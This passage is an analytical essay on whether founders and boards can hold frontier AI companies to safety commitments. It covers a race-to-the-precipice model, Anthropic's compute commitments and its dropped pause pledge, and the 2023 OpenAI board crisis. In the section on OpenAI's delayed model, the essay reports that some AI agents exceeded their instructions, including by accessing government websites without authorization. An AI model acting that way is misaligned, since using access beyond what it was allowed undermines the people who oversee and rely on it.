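*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of the pressure from competitors. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

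The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI turns out well rather than causing a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither team can do better by changing its own safety level while the other's stays the same. For two teams it is

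*s* = μ / (2*e*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. If μ is 1 and *e* is 0.8, each team chooses 1 / 1.6 = 0.625, and the chance of a disaster is 37.5%.

The teams stop there because a further small cut in safety would gain them nothing overall. If one team lowers its safety level by another 0.01, it becomes 1 percentage point more likely to win. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 to the team, so it gains 0.005. But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and a win is now 1 percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If both teams had started at complete safety, the same cut would have gained a team 0.008 and lost it only 0.005, so both would have started cutting.

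Both teams in this example would prefer a race in which everyone took full precautions, but each has a reason to cut its own, even though neither is greedy or careless. Adding a third team with the same values raises the chance of a disaster to 58%, which counts against the view of some founders that the world needs one more careful company. Lowering *e* to 0.5 in the two-team race removes the danger, because both teams then choose complete safety.

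AI companies know more about each other than these teams do, since they publish test results and can try each other's products. If every team's capability is public, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. When *e* is 0.8, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of a disaster with two teams, averaged over all possible leads, is 59%.

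These percentages are only illustrations. The race ends with one winner, whereas real companies release many models and can lose customers by releasing a bad one. The teams also have no regulator and cannot sign agreements with each other. But the model shows that wanting to avoid a disaster is not enough to make a team take full precautions.

### Rivals who seem reckless

Founders with a safety mission can still have high enmity (a high *e*), although the mission should in principle lower it, because a founder who only wants AI to turn out well should not mind who builds it. Several AI founders started their companies because they distrusted the people already in the race. A founder who expects a rival to misuse powerful AI will see the rival's success as little better than a disaster.

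A founder may also expect the rival to take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team follows the same strategy, but their payoffs can also be used to calculate a founder's best response to a rival who seems reckless. With μ still at 1 and *e* at 0.8, the founder's best safety level falls from 0.625 to about 0.33 if the founder believes the rival will take no precautions. It falls because the rival gains a head start by skipping precautions, and the outcome can only be good if the founder wins.

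Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the founder is right about the rival.

| Chance of a disaster | Rival takes no precautions | Rival chooses 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder stays at 0.625 | 96% | 37.5% |
| Founder cuts to 0.33 | 93% | 59% |

The founder's cut lowers the chance of a disaster by about 3 percentage points if the rival is reckless, but raises it by about 22 points if the rival is as careful as the founder used to be. Cutting is safer for the world than not cutting only if the founder is more than about 88% sure that the rival is reckless. A careful rival who notices the cut has a reason to cut too.

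A sincere founder can do a lot of harm by judging competitors too harshly. Founders usually know little about what happens inside other companies. An independent overseer could at least ask the founder for evidence.

### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Fundraising brings in people who can pressure the founder. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a good price for a company and plans to raise its profits by dropping its principles. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale won't decide the outcome, so even those who share the principles may sell. A board that wants to stay in charge may therefore drop the principles before a bidder appears.

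Anthropic's founders have strong protection against being outvoted by investors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. It also describes a class of nonvoting shares, held mainly by the company's business partners.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. It focuses mainly on "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits. Salaried employees want a stable employer and suppliers want to be sure of payment, so both have a reason to oppose big gambles. But if they hold shares, they gain a great deal when a gamble succeeds. Unlike most shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving.

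In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. When the board fired Altman in 2023, employees and Microsoft helped bring him back.

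Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the employees were motivated by their shares and how much by loyalty to Altman, so this part of the argument is speculative. Employees can also push a company towards caution. Many AI safety researchers joined for the mission and could easily find another job if the company abandoned it. A founder who depends on employees who are hard to replace will probably drift towards what they want, which could be more profit or more safety.

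The chapter considers paying staff with shares whose number depends on whether the company meets its safety goals. Whoever measured safety would then have a lot of influence over everyone's pay. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so even this remedy needs an independent overseer. These shares also usually pay out after about three years, while some of the harm from a model might appear much later.

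A company could also borrow money that it would not have to repay if it kept its social commitments, and use that money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. It would be hard to find enough lenders who care about the mission, especially for a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic published finances that show how much it has promised its suppliers. News reports gave very different totals. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

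The public filing of October 26 left the overall total blank, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, points out, so readers had to work out their own:

- **$417 billion.** Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported this figure for future leases of computing power and infrastructure.
- **$542–567 billion.** Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $125–150 billion for further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.
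- **About $800 billion.** The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave this estimate after a close reading of the filing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, on November 2. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These two totals are larger than the earlier ones mainly because they combine leases with purchase commitments and include contracts signed in the autumn. The $900.9 billion figure is the most complete, although a small part of it is not for computing.

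Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total came from contracts that still had conditions to meet or that a party could end, leaving about $682 billion on firmer terms. But the total excluded another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

Anthropic's founders could probably afford to pause training. The company has about $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, so it could cover those payments from savings even if growth stopped. It could also keep selling its existing models during the pause.

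A long pause would be much harder to afford. Anthropic expects commitments of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. After the first year, these average roughly $117 billion a year, far more than it currently earns. Its customers have made no comparable commitment, and Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Many might switch to a rival that released a better model during the pause.

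Amodei acknowledged this problem at a conference in December 2025, when he said that Anthropic must reserve computing power years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Reserving too little would send customers to competitors, while reserving too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario that it expected to exceed about nine times out of ten. That is sensible financial planning, but it is unclear whether the scenario allows for a voluntary pause.

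Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even for capacity it never uses. All three compete with Anthropic, and are also its investors and customers. Anthropic has also agreed to deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI. A company with such commitments would still have to pay its competitors if it slowed development for safety and they did not.

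Anthropic's founders chose to sign these computing contracts. They think the company needs the computing power to stay among the leaders, and that being among the leaders serves the mission. But each contract makes it more expensive for the company to slow down if it later decides it should.

### The pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined several levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that models at each level would need. The company publicly promised not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready.

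*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in the commitment. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy, so that the company might lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

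This is the reckless-rival argument from the race model. The original clause required overwhelming evidence about one rival, while the broader one could apply to almost any competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would judge whether its conditions had been met.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules before models became very dangerous. Some did, but US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic thought some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that full protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

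The tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic said that it had added safeguards in doubtful cases, but that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act.

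Anthropic argued mainly that if it stopped to build better safeguards and its competitors did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan similarly told Time that nobody would really benefit if Anthropic stopped training models, and that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Kaplan, a co-founder, was also the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person responsible for making sure the company kept to the policy was defending the removal of its most demanding promise.

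Anthropic also admitted that the high cost of new safeguards or a pause had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. That is a good argument both for changing the policy and for letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic still promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors did. It had put these in place in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost, so the policy had made a practical difference. In place of the pause, the company offered a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It moved the strictest security standard from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

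Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pause would make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps government action, but admitting to a high risk in a report and justifying going ahead probably won't. They also thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. Although the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, Anthropic had let people believe it was binding.

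They thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for others, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also pointed out that it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out of its reports. They added that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

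But Williams and Freund became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They thought that leaving the promise in place and relying on its escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added very little risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

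This defence is fair to Anthropic, but it does not support relying on founders. If even sincere founders cannot keep a safety promise while their competitors make none, the public needs rules that bind every company. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down on its own.

The change may soon have practical consequences. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in the November 2 filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level at a less demanding threshold, when a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only recommends that the industry make a strong argument of this kind, and commits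 itself to pursuing the relevant non-binding goals.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the same week that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, it refused the Pentagon's demand to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

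President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

Amodei announced the refusal himself, and no outside overseer required it. The contract was small for Anthropic, but the company's finance chief told the court that the government's measures could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Revenue still grew, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter (implied by the figures in Rijo's article) to $11.6 billion in the second. The refusal may have cost Anthropic fairly little, but Amodei could not have known that in February.

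He also had commercial reasons to refuse. Claude quickly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same limits. Anthropic might have lost some researchers if he had given in. In this case, employees' influence probably strengthened the founder's commitment, contrary to the amoral drift argument.

This is the best recent evidence that a founder will accept a serious financial risk for a principle. It is weaker evidence about risk oversight, because the dispute was about what a customer could do with an existing model, not whether Anthropic's own research was too dangerous to continue. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so the military did not have to go without advanced AI.

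### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required the restriction, so its leaders apparently made the choice at their own discretion.

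Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales because of the restriction. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This suggests that Anthropic used the time to make a wider release safer.

But Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. In the third quarter it was still spending $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The restriction also brought publicity, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Even so, the danger was probably real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding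 them.

### OpenAI's delayed model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

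A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

The researchers influenced the decision, but it isn't clear whether they, Altman or someone else had the final say. The delay came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been especially useful to show. OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost weeks of sales rather than years.

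OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Technology companies were under new pressure to answer for misuse of their models, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House the next day for a meeting on AI safety, so another incident would have been very embarrassing. Altman and other industry leaders were also calling for a general slowdown, which may have made OpenAI less afraid that rivals would overtake it during the delay. In the race model, a team can most easily be careful when caution is least likely to let rivals overtake it.

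The delay is still encouraging, because researchers at a company under heavy commercial pressure raised a concern and the company acted on it. But neither OpenAI's delay nor Anthropic's two decisions required a company to give up its place among the leaders. Anthropic's pause commitment could have required that, and the company dropped the commitment before it was tested.

### xAI's public benefit status

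Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a legal purpose that included having a positive effect on society and the environment. By May 2024 the company had given up this status. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its own founding mission.

The change doesn't prove that Musk cared less about safety, since the legal duty was vague and hard for outsiders to enforce. xAI may also have had ordinary business reasons for it. But the company did not announce the change, and most people learned of it only when CNBC reported it in August 2025, more than a year later.

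## Whether a board can restrain a founder: OpenAI in November 2023

When a founder's commitment weakens, or colleagues stop believing in it, the board is supposed to step in. OpenAI's board had unusually strong legal powers to do this. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors used them to fire Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats.

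Both supporters and critics of founder control cite this episode. For a long time they had little evidence about it, but much more has since come out, mostly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026.

### What the board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later added for-profit subsidiaries to pay for computing power and staff. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the charity's board still governed the whole organisation, and a cap limited what investors could earn. The directors chose their own successors. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board. The directors owed a legal duty to the charity's mission but none to investors in the for-profit business, so they could fire Altman without warning Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

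| Director | Main job in November 2023 | Part in the firing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his job and seat | Back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Lost his seat as chair | Returned to OpenAI but not to the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted to fire Altman | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted to fire Altman | Stayed |
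| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | Voted to fire Altman | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Chief executive of GeoSim Systems | Voted to fire Altman | Left the board |

On paper, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were about as independent as overseers can be. As outsiders, they did not depend on Altman for a salary, and OpenAI's published rules said that its independent directors held no equity, so they would not profit from a successful launch.

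But the outsiders held only three of the six votes, so they needed Sutskever, a co-founder who did own equity. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". So the board could act against one founder only because several directors happened to leave and another founder had turned against him.

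### Five days in November

The directors told Altman he was fired only minutes before they told the public, according to a timeline from Brockman that The Information covered in *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Their statement accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.

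OpenAI's executives then warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered the meeting, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since the directors' duty was to the mission, not the business. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough.

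That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles, which he could not describe.

By Monday, November 20, the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Most of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. That night a vice president, Anna Makanju, told staff that Altman, Shear and the directors were still talking and would continue on Tuesday, according to *OpenAI exec to employees* (2023).

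Accounts differ on how many employees signed the letter. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, gives 700 of 770, or 91%. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* gives more than 750, which would be at least 97%. Staff kept signing after the letter became public, so the higher figure is probably a later count. Either way, the board could not have kept the company running with only the employees who had not signed.

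Investors could not vote the directors out, and they stood to lose almost everything if the staff left. The staff's threat to leave gave investors leverage that they did not have under the legal documents.

OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return late on Tuesday, November 21, in San Francisco, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so some accounts say he was gone for four days and others say five. He returned as chief executive but did not immediately regain his board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favorable to Altman.

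### What the directors say Altman did not tell them

In her first long account, given on a podcast in May 2024, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors took so long to act because he had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

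Toner's best-known example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. At the trial, Toner said the news had not surprised her because she was used to the board not being very well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto.

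Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist. They rejected the claims about OpenAI and pointed out that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable answer about ChatGPT, because few people at OpenAI expected it to become famous and a chief executive need not tell directors about every experiment. But it does not address Toner's other examples.

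She said, for instance, that Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. If she is right, the board could not properly judge which of its members were independent.

The claims about safety approvals matter most for risk oversight. Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes were working. Murati testified in a deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Altman's statement was incorrect. Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's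 "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

Sutskever had included this incident, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, in his memo to the outside directors. But he admitted in his deposition that Murati was his only source. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts. It doesn't establish whether Altman lied or had misunderstood the lawyers, or whether anyone released the model without a review.

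GPT-4's release in India was another warning sign for the directors, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. McCauley testified that she worried Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. This complaint is serious because a charity's board that meets a few times a year must rely almost entirely on what executives report to control a technology company.

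The last dispute was about Toner's seat. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Both she and McCauley said that Altman then misled other directors to try to remove her, including by misstating McCauley's views. Altman may have had a fair complaint about the paper. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point told Altman he supported asking her to leave. The directors objected to how Altman tried to remove her. A chief executive who can get one director removed by misstating another's views threatens the independence of the whole board.

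Altman denies being dishonest. He told the jury in May 2026, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, but not the report.

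WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors acted within their broad discretion and expected the firing to ease the company's management problems. But they acted in haste, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

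Both sides can find support in the summary. The lawyers found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, which means that the directors did doubt Altman's candour, but the summary does not settle whether he had lied to them. The phrase about removal is also weaker than it sounds, because a board may have good grounds to fire a chief executive without being obliged to.

Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the same deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI paid for the review. They may well have been fair, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But outsiders have to rely on a summary that the board released the same day it announced its full confidence in Altman.

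People still disagree about how much the firing had to do with safety. Fried and Reiter write that it was "apparently in part for safety-related reasons", which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding. Toner denied in 2023 that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. She said the decision was about their ability "to effectively supervise the company", according to Fortune (2023). Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers rebutted a safety complaint the old board had never made.

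These accounts can be reconciled. The directors thought they could not count on Altman to tell them if a product were dangerous, though they do not seem to have thought that any particular product was. For a board responsible for overseeing risk, that is a kind of safety concern, even if a lawyer would classify it as a matter of trust.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped to fund. He sought Altman's removal and up to $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned the mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it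 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal.

So no court has decided whether Altman misled his directors. The trial is useful because witnesses gave evidence under oath, and in more detail than was available before. Most of them had something at stake. Musk owns a competitor, and Murati and Sutskever have both started AI companies. Still, some of their testimony was awkward for them. Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that he had later signed the letter to bring Altman back. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, he told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

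### Why the firing did not last

The board's first problem was that most of its information came from Altman, the man it was overseeing. When the outside directors wanted evidence that he was not being honest with them, they had to get it secretly from his subordinates. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and thought most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

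The secrecy made it hard to check anything. The memo listed several people the directors could talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so. Some of the memo was third-hand. Its claim that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job for similar behaviour came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Sutskever never tried to verify it. At his deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

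In the directors' defence, both ways of investigating Altman had serious drawbacks. If they investigated openly, he could organise against them, and if they investigated secretly, they could not ask him or most of the witnesses for their accounts. A permanent internal audit team reporting to the board might have helped, because auditors ask questions routinely, and a few more would have drawn little attention.

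The directors could not explain why they had fired Altman. Their short statement led people to guess at a terrible scandal or a dangerous invention, and they gave no further explanation. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company might be "completely blowing up". The directors may have held back partly to protect their sources, but they could have avoided this problem by agreeing on an explanation with those sources beforehand. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so perhaps nobody thought an explanation was urgent.

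Microsoft then offered jobs to the staff. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had broad rights to use its technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed work fairly quickly. The offer also weakened the board's most extreme option, which was to let the company collapse. Toner may have been right that a charity devoted to humanity could properly do this, but it would have protected people only if the work had stopped. More likely, the same researchers would have carried on at Microsoft with the same founder in charge and no charity above him.

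Employees also had a financial reason to want the company to stay intact. They were already expecting the share sale that went ahead in February 2024. Someone whose shares had been worth $1 million at the price earlier in 2023 could hope to sell them for about $2.8 million, but would get nothing if the company fell apart.

Employees' expectations of one another also mattered. If most colleagues left, anyone who stayed would own shares in a company with few staff. If few left, signing the letter carried little risk, because signers had only threatened to leave. Signing was therefore the safer choice whatever a person thought of Altman, and each new signature made it safer. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever gave a similar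 reason.

Equity could also keep people quiet after they had left. Hetzner reports that until May 2024, former employees could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares to avoid being bound by this clause. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause, but should have. Such a clause is bad for a board that relies on staff for information the chief executive does not give it.

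### Did independence fail, or did the board?

A supporter of founder control can read these events as a failure of independence, in which directors with no stake in the company and little experience of running a board nearly destroyed the company over complaints they had not checked. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In Goshen and Squire's terms, the outsiders had low conflict costs and very high competence costs.

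There is something to this, but the outsiders also had information from insiders. Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote the memo, and the chief technology officer supplied the evidence. Sutskever had worked beside the employees for years and still misjudged their reaction as badly as anyone, which suggests that inside knowledge does not reliably prevent this kind of mistake.

Others think the board's independence was never backed by real power. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they did not control the computing power, the money or the loyalty of the staff, and all three mattered more than the charity's bylaws. Altman had said in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and he was right, but there is no good evidence that it could have kept him out once Microsoft had offered to hire all the staff.

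A third view is that the board had enough power but the directors wasted it. They might have won if they had conducted a proper inquiry, explained their decision publicly, found a successor who wanted the job and privately warned Microsoft. WilmerHale's findings support this view more than any other. It is also the most useful view for other boards, since they can improve their preparation. But each of these steps would have involved more people, and the directors feared that Altman would find out and stop them. They may have been wrong about that, but Sutskever, who knew him well, thought the same.

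One could also see the staff's attachment to Altman as the real danger. If more than nine in ten employees will leave when a founder does, no internal body can remove that founder, however badly he behaves. Staff were probably less attached to Altman than the letter suggests, since people signed it for reasons that had little to do with admiration. But even a founder whom staff do not admire is impossible to remove if everyone expects the company to fall apart without him.

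The board seems to have lost because it lacked real power, and to have lost so quickly because it was unprepared. The case against independence itself is weaker. The outside directors acted on their doubts about a celebrated founder just as his company was becoming one of the most valuable in the world, which a dependent board probably would not have done.

The episode is also an indirect test of risk oversight, because the directors were not trying to block a dangerous model. Nobody knows whether the staff would have revolted if the board had instead delayed a release for a month. Delaying a release does not force everyone to choose between the founder and the board, as firing the founder does. OpenAI has since given a safety committee the narrower power to delay releases.

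### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter worry that the overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic will be too aggressive, whereas people who worry about these companies' structures usually expect them to be too timid. They call the directors of OpenAI's charity "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning that investors did not choose them and cannot remove them, and that they may sacrifice as much profit as they think the mission needs. Such guardians lose nothing when the company suffers, so they have little reason to avoid a disastrous fight. Investors and employees then use whatever other power they have, and the guardians can end up with less influence than before. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can be "worse than useless" and can harm both investors and their own mission.

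Their first example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that a board of independent directors would protect the brand's social mission. These directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters concerning that mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

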